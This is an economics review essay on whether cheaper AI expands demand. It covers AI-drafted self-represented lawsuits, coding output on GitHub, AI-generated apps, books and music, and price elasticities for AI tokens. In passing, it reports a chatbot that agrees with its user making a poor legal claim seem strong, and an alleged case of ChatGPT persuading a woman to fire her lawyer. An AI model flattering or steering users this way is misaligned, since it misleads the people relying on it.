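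| Complaints not on standard forms, after ChatGPT | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in wins could easily be chance, since only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment and plaintiffs won about three of them. The difference in dismissals is more reliable. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI supplies citations more easily than the specific facts a federal complaint needs. Easier drafting may also lead people to file weaker cases, and a chatbot that agrees with its user may make a poor claim seem strong.

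The two studies' results are compatible, although they seem to disagree about whether cases are getting weaker. Flagged complaints made up only about a sixth of the finished cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison, so a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher among them would raise the overall rate by little more than one point. Shah and Levy's figures are consistent with a change that small.

Neither study shows whether AI left a particular plaintiff better off. Someone who would never have sued without AI has gained a chance of a settlement, even if a judge will probably dismiss her case. She may also have spent $405 and several months on a claim that a lawyer would have advised her to drop. Many of the newer cases are still open, and their outcomes could differ from those of the cases that ended quickly.

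Cohen-Sasson also found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Because total self-represented filings rose by 55%, the number with a waiver still grew by about 30%, while the number without one grew by about 70%. AI has probably helped people in both groups to file, but most of the growth came from those who could pay.

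### Did AI cause the increase?

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy's data can't support the conclusion that AI is driving the increase. It points out that household debt and missed payments have risen since 2021, and that people who fall behind on debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. But more debt lawsuits would increase the number of self-represented defendants, and that number fell.

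A weak economy could also produce more plaintiffs, for example because more people lose their jobs. Georgetown Law notes that the self-represented share rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, during and after a deep recession. But in the court records used in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, the annual share stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022. The economy may have contributed to the recent rise, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

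Georgetown Law also suggests that people went to court themselves in 2025 because federal agencies stopped suing on their behalf. This may well explain part of that year's jump, but more than half of the rise in the self-represented share since fiscal 2023 had happened by September 2024, before the change of administration.

Its third objection concerns software that detects AI-written text. Shah and Levy ran a detector called Pangram on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share flagged then rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. Georgetown Law objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for Pangram did not include legal documents, and that detectors tend to mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI. But the 800 older complaints are a test on legal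 documents, and non-native speakers filed complaints in those years too. Detectors also miss AI text that someone has edited, as Georgetown Law points out, but that would make the true share higher than 18%.

A more important limitation of the detector results is that the sample includes complaints by lawyers, and probably too many of them, so the results show that AI is writing complaints but not who is using it. Cohen-Sasson's analysis helps because it covers only self-represented plaintiffs and uses a different method. AI text has also spread to state courts, which handle over 90% of American lawsuits. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of this year's civil suits, excluding debt collection, in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties.

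AI very likely caused a large part of the increase up to 2025. It fits the timing, the kinds of case, the rise in plaintiffs rather than defendants, and the text of the complaints, and no other explanation fits all four. The study doesn't prove causation, as Georgetown Law points out and Shah and Levy acknowledge, because everyone gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, which left no unaffected group for comparison.

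Figures for 2026 will be harder to interpret. Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) reports that a senior judge expects the court's caseload to double this year, partly because of AI but also because of petitions from detained immigrants. In Australia, EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) reports that such cases rose from 477 to 861 in a year, but the court's figures don't link the rise to AI.

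### When one side's filing is the other side's cost

A tenant can pay $30 to have her lease read without creating work for anyone else, but if she sues her landlord, he has to respond and a judge has to read what both of them file. Use of legal services can therefore grow a lot while the people involved gain little.

Economists have a simple model of such contests. Suppose two sides dispute a sum *V*, each page they file costs *c*, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the pages. If one side files *x* pages and the other *y*, the first side's expected gain is

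*V* × *x* / (*x* + *y*) − *c* × *x*

When both sides choose the number of pages that suits them best, each files *V* / (4*c*) pages. In a $40,000 dispute at $100 a page, each side files 100 pages and spends $10,000. If AI lowers the cost to $10 a page, each side files 1,000 pages, still spends $10,000 and still wins half the time, but the judge has ten times as much to read.

The same model gives a very different result if AI helps only the weaker side. Someone whose pages cost nine times as much as her opponent's wins 10% of the time, but if AI makes their costs equal, she wins half the time. The model exaggerates both effects, because real judges consider the merits of a case rather than counting pages. But it shows that extra filing can be wasteful when both sides already have lawyers and can make a dispute fairer when one side had none.

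Docket entries per case rose by 38% in self-represented cases and by 23% in the others. There are also more self-represented cases, so the total number of entries in these cases has risen by 158% in an average court.

*Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) includes accounts from lawyers for employers and businesses of what it costs their clients to face people who represent themselves. One says that an employment case against a self-represented worker costs 10% to 15% more to defend than a typical one. Another received replies to her filings within an hour. These accounts come from one side and probably feature the worst cases. Part of the extra cost may come from valid claims that a company could previously ignore because the worker had no lawyer.

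The number of federal judges can't easily grow to match, because Congress sets it. Interim guidance from the courts' governing body also bars these judges from using AI to draft opinions. *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports a similar concern about court capacity from Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's appeal court. So far, though, American federal courts are keeping up, resolving about the same share of self-represented cases within 180 days as they did between 2015 and 2019.

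### Will lawyers get more work?

Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, predicts that AI will expand lawyers' work. Lower costs will bring in clients who couldn't afford a lawyer before, including many of the people behind the 92% figure. Clients will come to expect more thorough work, and lawyers will have new tasks such as checking AI output.

The federal data give this argument mixed support. Many new people have come to court, but without lawyers, and there were slightly fewer represented cases in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2019. The 92% figure is also a poor measure of potential clients, because people never took most of those problems to a lawyer. Chang's point about thoroughness has better support, because represented cases now have more docket entries. But AI may have written much of the extra material, so lawyers may not be working longer hours.

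Some of the new tasks give lawyers paid work but don't help anyone resolve a genuine dispute. Strom describes a case in which a law firm asked for more than $210,000 for the time it spent looking up fake citations and answering a self-represented plaintiff's bad-faith filings. The judge awarded it more than $66,000.

Abramowicz, in *Law's Cost Disease* (2025), is more cautious about lawyers' prospects, which he says depend on how strongly demand for litigation responds to its cost. In his model, each side makes an imperfect estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning. They go to court if the plaintiff's estimate exceeds the defendant's by more than the combined cost of litigation as a share of the sum in dispute. When litigation gets cheaper, smaller disagreements can prevent a settlement.

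In the model's central case, halving the cost of litigation multiplies the amount of litigation by 2.3. If lawyers' prices also halve, their total revenue rises by about 15%. But under other plausible assumptions the multiple ranges from 1.0 to 3.4, so revenue could fall by as much as half or rise by as much as 70%. Abramowicz doesn't claim to know which assumptions are right, because researchers can observe lawsuits but not the disputes that never become lawsuits.

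The federal figures can't settle the question either. Self-represented cases have grown only about 1.8-fold, even though a chatbot can now draft a complaint for almost nothing. This suggests that drafting was only one of several obstacles, since plaintiffs still have to pay the filing fee and pursue the case for months. The growth is weak evidence of how clients would respond if lawyers halved their prices.

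Abramowicz also thought it hard to predict whether AI would lead more people to hire lawyers or to represent themselves. Up to 2025, the growth in federal court came mainly from people representing themselves. He expects cheaper litigation to bring more trials, but trials usually take longer than 180 days, so the early outcomes can't be used to test this. He warns that if filings rise too far, judges may impose new procedural hurdles, which would make it harder again for people without lawyers to sue.

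### Help that never reaches a court

Most legal problems never become lawsuits. In Sandefur's study, only 8% of the situations she examined in detail involved a court or tribunal. Low-income Americans who talked to a lawyer most often wanted advice (59% of problems), but also representation (39%), help with forms (35%) and help negotiating (30%). A chatbot can already give advice and fill in forms, but it can't appear in court.

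Successful help of this kind rarely leaves a public record. If a well-written letter persuades a landlord to return a deposit, the dispute never reaches court. A clearer contract may prevent a dispute, so good advice could even reduce the number of lawsuits. Success can also be hard to recognise in court records. If the immigration agency decides a Vermont plaintiff's application soon after she sues, she has what she sued for, but her case may end without a judgment in her favour.

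Chatbots have become more willing to give legal advice. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) notes that Anthropic's 2023 guidelines told its model to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer instead. The 2026 version says the model can be like a "brilliant friend" with a lawyer's knowledge. People now ask chatbots about evictions, debts and medical malpractice. Some have used the answers successfully, while others have relied on wrong information or cited cases that don't exist.

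Chatbots may not be allowed to keep giving this help. Most American states let people who aren't lawyers explain the law in general but not apply it to someone's situation, and the audit argues that chatbots break this rule. New York legislators have considered banning AI from giving legal advice, according to Strom. An insurer has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT persuaded a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a dispute she had settled. A strict ban would protect people from bad advice, but would also take away the only advice some can get.

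The additional federal lawsuits would close little of the gap even if they all succeeded. There are about 18,000 more self-represented cases a year than before AI, equal to 2% of the requests that legal aid offices turn away. A randomized trial among the people turned away would be much more informative. Researchers could offer half of them a good AI tool, then compare how many in each group kept their homes, benefits or money. Shah and Levy cite randomized trials in which human legal help improved people's outcomes.

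## Is the extra software, music and writing being used?

AI has made apps, songs and books much cheaper to produce, and far more of them now appear. Unlike the legal complaints that AI helps people file, which a judge has to read, these can go unused. It is harder to find out how much of the extra output people use, partly because some of it was meant for only one person.

### Work that nobody would have done

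The most direct evidence that AI leads to new work comes from Anthropic, which sells AI. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers about how they used its model Claude (Anthropic, 2025). On average, they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. The questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, defines this as work that "no one would have done" if Claude hadn't. They used Claude for 59% of their work, so the new work came to roughly 16% of everything they did.

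Their examples include interactive data dashboards, extra tests and documentation, and experiments that would have taken too long by hand. They also mentioned "papercuts", small annoyances that nobody had found time to fix. Anthropic checked records of Claude Code, its programming tool, and found that 8.6% of tasks involved a papercut. One researcher had many copies of Claude try different approaches to the same problem at once.

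The 27% is a rough figure. Respondents gave their names to their own employer, and people who like Claude were probably more willing to answer. Respondents also had to choose from five bands, starting with 0–20%. If Anthropic used the midpoint of each band, someone whose true answer was zero counted as 10%. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. Anthropic cites a study in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI sped them up, when they were 19% slower with it.

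The survey also didn't cover what the new work was worth. As with Dupuit's slate, the time it used to take sets an upper limit on its value. If an engineer used to skip a dashboard because it took ten hours to build by hand, the dashboard is worth less to her than ten hours of her time. The new work, 27% of the total, therefore probably accounts for less than 27% of the total value. This reasoning fails when people lacked skill rather than time, and Anthropic reports that much of the new work was outside people's main expertise.

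Comparable evidence about other workers is scarce. The closest is a larger survey by METR (2026), the nonprofit that ran the study of experienced programmers. METR asked separately how much faster AI makes people and how much more valuable it makes their work. It notes that the speed figure can be too high if people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that "would otherwise not have been worth prioritizing".

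### From code to finished software

Programmers' records show more reliably how much extra work turns into a finished product. Many programmers keep their code on GitHub, a website that logs each step. A programmer saves a batch of changes as a "commit", then submits a "pull request" to ask colleagues to review the changes and add them to the project. A "release" is a version ready for other people to install.

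Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, which reduced the risk that the comparison group was using the same tools undetected. People often try a new tool at the start of a busy period, so the matched programmer also had to have submitted a pull request on the corresponding day.

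The study covers three successive generations of coding tools: autocomplete that suggests code as the programmer types, agents that write and edit code while the programmer watches, and agents that work on a task alone. The table gives the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Its last column sums the three generations' effects, which the researchers estimated separately.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Autocomplete, according to the fitted model | All three generations |
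|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | starting point | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 30% |

The 180% is an average of individual percentages, and the least active programmers gained the most. If one person goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but their total output grows by only 11%. Total code output has therefore probably grown by less than the table suggests.

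Busy periods are unlikely to explain most of the effect. The researchers ran the same comparison for two tools without AI. There was no lasting increase in commits after people subscribed to GitHub Pro, and a 23% increase after they adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. The increase was 109% with the agents that programmers supervise.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by weak links, the stages that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the effort of reviewing and assembling it. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A*, and people put the same effort as before into the next stage. With the fitted values, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

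*G* = (0.75 × *A*^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 means that a 1% increase at one stage initially raises output at the next by 0.75%. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula gives 54% more files. Applying the formula again to that result gives 30% more commits, and three more rounds give 9% more releases. Even if AI could write unlimited code, releases would still rise by only 9% under this formula.

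The researchers chose two parameters to fit five results from a 2022 tool, and assumed that programmers don't spend the time they save on reviewing. They call the exercise suggestive. Newer tools have already exceeded the formula's limit. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, probably because they help with commits and pull requests as well as with writing code. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article by Eastwood from MIT's business school, Demirer recommends moving people to the later stages, such as releasing and maintaining products.

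### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that pushed much more code through those later stages. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. In the study's sample of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, the average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

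The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance. He and colleagues attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase happened for everyone at about the same time, so they can't tell how much of it AI caused.

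Reviewing became the bottleneck, because total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The company dealt with this mainly by using AI for more of the checking, and by the end AI reviewed 84% of pull requests. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes. That is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but flaws that make software harder to maintain could take years to show. Spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer a month, or about $19 per pull request. That is cheap if customers use the new features, but the study did not measure whether they do or what else the extra code achieved.

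The two research teams explain differently why the gains grow over time. Demirer and colleagues credit better models, because the effect of Claude Code rose sharply after a new model came out. At the company He and colleagues studied, the gains grew as developers used AI more, and AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after new releases. That comparison is imprecise because few developers there still worked without AI. If better models are the main cause, gains in finished software could catch up with gains in code without companies waiting for staff to gain experience.

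### More apps, but not more use

Releases still don't show whether anyone wants the software, so Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in several online stores and measured how much each month's new apps were used in their first three months. They measured use by the number of ratings in Apple's store and by downloads in the other two stores in the table.

| Store | New apps a month, before | New apps a month, 2026 | Total use of new apps |
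|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 | Flat |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | about 60,000 | Flat |
| Chrome Web Store | about 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 | Falling, as it was before |

A fourth site, SourceForge, which mainly offers desktop software, had no surge in new programs.

This is strong evidence that AI has not yet produced a wave of popular new apps. The researchers say their data also rule out a gain from better matching, in which people switch to apps that suit them better without using more apps overall. They point out that on Apple's store the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

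But that doesn't rule out better matching. The share of new apps that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, while the number of new apps at least doubled. If the share is still 14%, about a third more apps now reach ten ratings each month than before. The same total number of ratings spread over more apps could reflect better matching, or it could mean that people tried more apps and liked none of them.

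The two main explanations for the flat totals are that the additional apps are poor and that people have trouble finding the good ones among so many. The researchers can't tell which is right. They note that agents had been widely available for barely a year, and that new products often need several rounds of improvement before they attract users.

The study also misses most of the people who matter for the new-market argument. It covers only programmers who were already active on GitHub, and its estimate for releases includes only those who had released something before. It leaves out tools such as Lovable and Replit, which help people who can't program to build software. It also leaves out programs that companies build for their own staff, so if Levie's ten-person services firm built the application it could never afford before, that program would not appear in any of these figures.

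### What extra books are worth to readers

The best estimate of what extra output is worth comes from books. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (NBER, 2026) reports that Amazon's store received about 100,000 new e-books a month in 2020–22 and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. For *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), Reimers and Waldfogel ran AI-detection software on more than 50,000 randomly chosen titles. The software found AI text in almost none of the books from before 2023, but in more than 60% of new ones at some point in 2025.

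Reimers and Waldfogel measured use mainly by the number of readers who had rated a book. Books with AI text had fewer ratings and lower scores, although the gap narrowed between 2023 and 2025. Much of the gap arose because inexperienced authors, and those whose earlier books had few readers, were more likely to use AI. Just over a third of it remained when Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author.

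To estimate what readers gain, they used a model that infers a book's appeal from how many people read it. In the simplest version, the benefit to readers is proportional to

ln(1 + *S*)

where *S* is the combined appeal of all the books on offer. Suppose the new books without AI text have a combined appeal of 1, and books with AI text add 0.1. The benefit rises from ln 2 to ln 2.1, or by 7%. A book that almost nobody reads adds almost nothing, however many such books there are.

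In the full model, which also accounts for readers choosing between similar books, the estimated gain from books with AI text is under 1% in 2023, just over 3% in 2024 and about 7% in 2025. These estimates assume that none of those books would exist without AI, which is reasonable for most of them because authors kept publishing about as many books without AI text as before.

In a first draft in January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel calculated that readers' benefit could rise by a quarter to a half in the long run, a forecast that isn't directly comparable with the 7% for 2025. The latest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), describes the gain only as modest. All the versions imply that readers' benefit has grown far more slowly than the number of books.

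Most of the improvement is in the middle of the market. According to NBER's summary, the 200th-best new book in a category is now better than the 200th-best used to be, but the top 100 are no better. Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026), written by someone who reads many mysteries of middling quality, describes having more of them as a modest gain, provided that readers can easily ignore the bad ones. Amazon doesn't make this easy, because it requires authors to tell the company when AI generated the text but doesn't tell customers.

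### Sales that come from other authors

Some books written with AI do sell. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the full text and daily sales of 14,419 self-published novels in popular genres such as romance and crime. Novels in which AI had written more than a quarter of the text made up 20% of the titles but 12.1% of sales around their launch. The most successful sold about 80,000 copies. By the second quarter of 2026, these novels accounted for roughly a fifth of all sales in the sample, up from almost none in early 2023.

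These sales aren't all new demand, because a reader who buys one romance may skip another. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared novels published in 2023 and 2025 and found that launch revenue per title fell in seven of eight genres for books with no AI text. These books held 88% of the top sales positions where AI was rarest and about 63% where it was most common. Both findings fit the idea that AI books take readers from other authors, although changes in fashion or in Amazon's recommendations could have contributed.

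The number of titles with sales in a given quarter grew 19-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while revenue grew only ninefold. These figures exaggerate how fast the market grew, because the sample contains only books published since January 2023 and so started almost empty. Comparing launch revenue avoids this problem, because each book's revenue is counted over the same length of time on sale.

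The same change can therefore give readers slightly more choice and reduce what authors who write without AI earn from each book. The 7% estimate covers only the effect on readers.

### Songs that few people hear

The gap between output and use looks even wider in music. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-made tracks a day. On peak days these tracks make up more than half of all uploads, but they account for only 1–3% of streams.

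Genuine listening is probably lower still. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning they were arranged to collect royalties. If that rate applied to a 2% share of streams, genuine plays of AI tracks would make up only 0.3% of all streams. Some of these tracks may exist only to earn money from fake plays, which would make them useful only to the fraudster.

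However, the comparison is unfair to AI music in two ways. Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations, so listeners are less likely to come across them. The comparison also sets a share of new uploads against a share of all listening, much of which goes to songs from earlier years. It would be fairer to compare new AI tracks with new tracks by little-known musicians, many of which also find few listeners.

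### Products for one person

Total use tends to understate the benefit of extra entertainment, because people's time is limited and extra supply mainly helps by giving them something they like better. This limit matters less for a program that does a chore, which can save an hour a week while taking only a few seconds to run.

Products for very few people can also be valuable without affecting the totals. Suppose AI leads to 50,000 more apps a month, and each has two users who would pay $20 for it. The apps are worth $2 million a month to their users but add only 100,000 downloads, a 0.05% increase in a store where new apps receive 200 million. Demirer and colleagues' measure would count every one of these apps as having failed to find an audience. The same goes for a song that someone makes for a friend's birthday and plays once.

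The download figures would look the same if the 50,000 apps were worthless, so they can't settle whether one-person software is a real new market. Asking the people who made these programs would help. METR asked people in a survey how much they would have to be paid to give up their AI tools. Their answers should capture the value of private programs along with everything else the tools do. A company like Anthropic could also check how many dashboards its staff still open three months after building them with Claude.

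## What do AI prices and economic statistics show about new demand?

App store download figures don't count programs that people write for their own use, but there is often a sales record for the AI that helped write them. Businesses and programmers buy much of their AI through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send text to a model and receive an answer. They pay for each token, a small unit of text, so economists can study prices and quantities much as they would for electricity.

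The best public data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of competing models. Its customers used 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion a week in October 2026, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026). OpenRouter is still a small part of the market, with a share of just under 1% according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). It is also unusual, because most of its customers develop apps and can easily switch models, and about half of the use is for programming.

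### Which price has fallen a thousandfold?

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) combined OpenRouter's data with records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. They found that the cheapest model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, cost about a thousandth of what that quality had cost two years earlier. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports a 600-fold fall, from $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to 10 cents for a comparable or better model in early 2026.

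Few customers' bills fell like that, because they moved to better models as prices came down. *LLMs werden radikal billiger* (asator) quotes the 2026 journal version of the study: "Firms are not simply buying the same intelligence more cheaply". New models aren't always cheaper, either. Willison notes in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new top models at higher prices in April 2026.

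The first row below comes from Demirer and colleagues and the others from Zhang and colleagues:

| Price | Change |
|---|---|
| Cheapest model as good as GPT-4 | about a 1,000-fold fall in two years |
| A given level of capability, across the models people buy | 71% fall a year, or about 12-fold in two years |
| Average token that customers buy | 17% fall a year |
| Models already on sale, weighted by use | 11% rise a year |

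These differences affect any estimate of elasticity. The average price fell 17% a year, or about 40% between February 2024 and October 2026, while use on OpenRouter grew almost 14,000-fold. Price alone could explain that growth only if the elasticity were about 19, which is implausibly high. Most of the growth must have come from better models, new customers and AI agents that use many tokens on each job.

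### How strongly do buyers respond to price?

Demirer and colleagues used open-source models to separate the effect of price from these other changes. Anyone can download and run these models, so several companies often host the same one at different prices. A simple comparison across all models gave an elasticity of 0.55, but more expensive models are often better, which hides some of the effect of price. Comparing hosts of the same model gave 1.08. The preferred estimate, 1.11, also accounts for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity.

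The researchers conclude that there is little scope for a Jevons effect in the short run, even though an elasticity above one suggests one. Suppose ten companies host the same model and each sells 100 units a day. If one cuts its price by 10% and sells 11 more units, all 11 may come from the other nine, leaving total use unchanged. The elasticity of total use should therefore be well below 1.11. OpenRouter's software also sends many requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so some of the measured response doesn't reflect customers' decisions. The margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so even the elasticity for a single host may be below one.

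In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic compared tasks instead of sellers, using data on what business customers did with Claude through the API. The most common tasks tended to cost more than the rare ones, probably because they were also more valuable. After adjusting for other differences between tasks, a 1% higher cost was associated with only 0.29% less use.

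Two other studies of OpenRouter fall between these results. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis, grouped each company's models into quality brackets and estimated an elasticity of 0.78, or 1.10 under a different assumption about the size of the whole market, which nobody can observe. Zhang and colleagues compared individual model versions and found an elasticity of about 0.7, but acknowledged having no good natural experiment in prices.

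| Study | What it compares | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same model | 1.11 |
| Lisk | Companies' models, grouped by quality | 0.78 or 1.10 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Model versions | about 0.7 |
| Appel and colleagues | Tasks | 0.29 |

The estimates differ partly because some alternatives are easier to switch between than others. A customer loses little by moving to a cheaper host of the same model, but someone who needs a contract checked can't substitute a cheaper service such as translation.

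The Anthropic figure also doesn't measure a response to a price change. Some tasks cost more than others largely because they need more text, not because Anthropic raised their price. The data leave out any task that nobody gives Claude at today's prices, so the comparison misses the new uses that matter most here.

None of these studies measures the long-run response. A firm may need months to decide whether to use AI, so it can leave its purchases unchanged after a price cut this week but buy far more after several years of falling prices. In *KI ist anders*, asator quotes the journal version's estimate that electricity took 40 years or more to spread through the economy and computers about 25. AI can spread faster because the internet already exists, but a hospital still has to retrain staff, redesign its work and satisfy regulators.

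When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell almost as much as use of the new model rose. But when Google and xAI launched fast, cheap models that year, Demirer and colleagues saw no matching decline in the use of other leading models. This suggests that the cheap models led people to use more AI in total, although use was already growing fast and xAI's model was free in a popular programming tool.

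### OpenAI's discounts in 2026

Customers faced a much larger price change in the summer of 2026. On July 27, OpenRouter began offering two new OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, at half price. Three days later OpenAI also cut their list prices, which Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) says the company attributed to more efficient systems. A third model, Sol, stayed at full price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares use during the sale with the previous 19 days:

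| Model | Price from July 30, compared with before | Daily tokens, compared with before | Implied spending, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 10% | 13.8 times | about 1.4 times |
| Terra | 40% | 5.6 times | about 2.2 times |
| Sol | 100% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

These figures imply elasticities of about 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra. Sol launched at the same time but hardly grew until its own discount in August, so the price cuts very likely caused most of the increase.

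The evidence of new demand is much weaker for the market as a whole. Luna and Terra's share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and about three quarters of that gain came from other companies' share. By contrast, MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* reports research by Fradkin and others in which newly launched models rarely took customers from rival companies. The difference may be that a 90% discount attracts customers who wouldn't switch for a slightly better model.

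Shares always add up to 100%, so they can't show whether total use grew. But OpenAI's tokens nearly doubled while its share rose from 7.1% to 12.4%, which implies that total use rose by less than 15%. OpenRouter had been growing by roughly 8% a week in 2026. At that rate, total use would have risen by more than 20% between the midpoints of the two periods, though growth may not have been that steady. There is therefore no sign that the sale increased total use.

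OpenRouter also reports that 32% of the sale's customers used the models again in the six days after it ended, and that daily tokens were 38% higher than during the sale. This doesn't show that people would pay the original price, because OpenAI's own price cuts presumably still applied, which would have left Luna at a fifth of its launch price.

### Why token sales can't identify new services

Even a perfect estimate of the demand for tokens wouldn't show how many new services people buy, because tokens are only one input to a service. Suppose tokens make up a share *s* of a service's cost, and customers' demand for the service has an elasticity of *e*. Let σ measure how easily the seller can replace other inputs, such as a lawyer's time, with tokens. If sellers compete and the prices of other inputs stay the same, the standard formula is

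token elasticity = *s* × *e* + (1 − *s*) × σ

A $20 contract review might need $1 of tokens and $19 of a lawyer's time, neither of which can replace the other. If *e* is 2, customers respond strongly to the price of a review, but the token elasticity is only 0.1. If customers instead want a fixed number of reviews (*e* is zero) but sellers can readily replace lawyers with AI (σ is 1.2), the token elasticity is 1.14. That is close to the estimate from OpenRouter, even though customers buy no more reviews than before.

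Demand for AI tokens can respond weakly to price even when there is a large unmet demand for expertise, and it can respond strongly only because AI is replacing human work. The case for new markets depends mainly on the price gap between a $300 lawyer and a $30 AI service, not on small changes in token prices.

Token counts are also a poor measure of how much work AI does. An agent that checks a contract ten times uses about ten times as many tokens as one that checks it once, but the customer still gets one checked contract. When a better model can do a job that no earlier model could, people may buy more tokens without any fall in price.

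### New services that GDP misses

National statistics cover the whole economy, but they record what people pay, not what a service is worth to them. If a million tenants each pay ten cents for a lease review worth $60 to them, they gain almost $60 million but add only $100,000 to measured spending. Many AI users pay nothing. Willison reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, of whom 50 million paid for a subscription.

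*AI Dark Output*, by the commercial research firm SemiAnalysis, uses "dark output" to mean valuable AI work that official statistics miss or distort. Some of it replaces human work, and some is new work that nobody would have paid a person to do. For example, if the cost of a literature review falls from $2,000 to $2, someone might order one before every interview. SemiAnalysis expects the new work to become much larger than the replaced work, but it has only anecdotal signs of how much new work there is today.

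Statistics can also show a decline when a service is growing. Legal advice has no natural unit to count, so officials estimate its quantity by dividing total spending by a price index. In the lease example, readings rose from 200 to 1,200 a year while spending fell from $60,000 to $36,000. If the price index covers only lawyers and stays at $300, the official calculation gives 120 readings, a 40% fall, even though the actual number rose sixfold.

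One of SemiAnalysis' examples overstates the problem. A firm replaces a $10,000 personnel service by doing the work itself with $10 of tokens, and SemiAnalysis concludes that gross domestic product (GDP) falls by $9,990. But GDP counts only final products, so it leaves out most of what firms buy from one another. The supplier loses $10,000 of income, the buyer gains $9,990 of profit and the AI company receives $10, which leaves GDP unchanged. The argument is stronger for households. A family that makes a will for 50 cents instead of $150 reduces measured spending, at least until it spends the savings on something else.

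National accounts value software that a firm writes for its own use at the cost of producing it. If Levie's ten-person firm builds an application in three days, the accounts record roughly three days' pay plus the AI bill, however useful the application is.

Dark output, meaning output that economic statistics miss, is difficult to test for. SemiAnalysis notes that computing and mathematical work accounts for 37% of use in Anthropic's data, yet investment in software has not risen above its earlier trend. It considers this an early sign of new dark output, but the figures would look the same if much of that AI work had little value. Its $1.5 trillion estimate measures the labour cost of tasks that AI could take over or assist with, so it can't show whether output is missing from the statistics.

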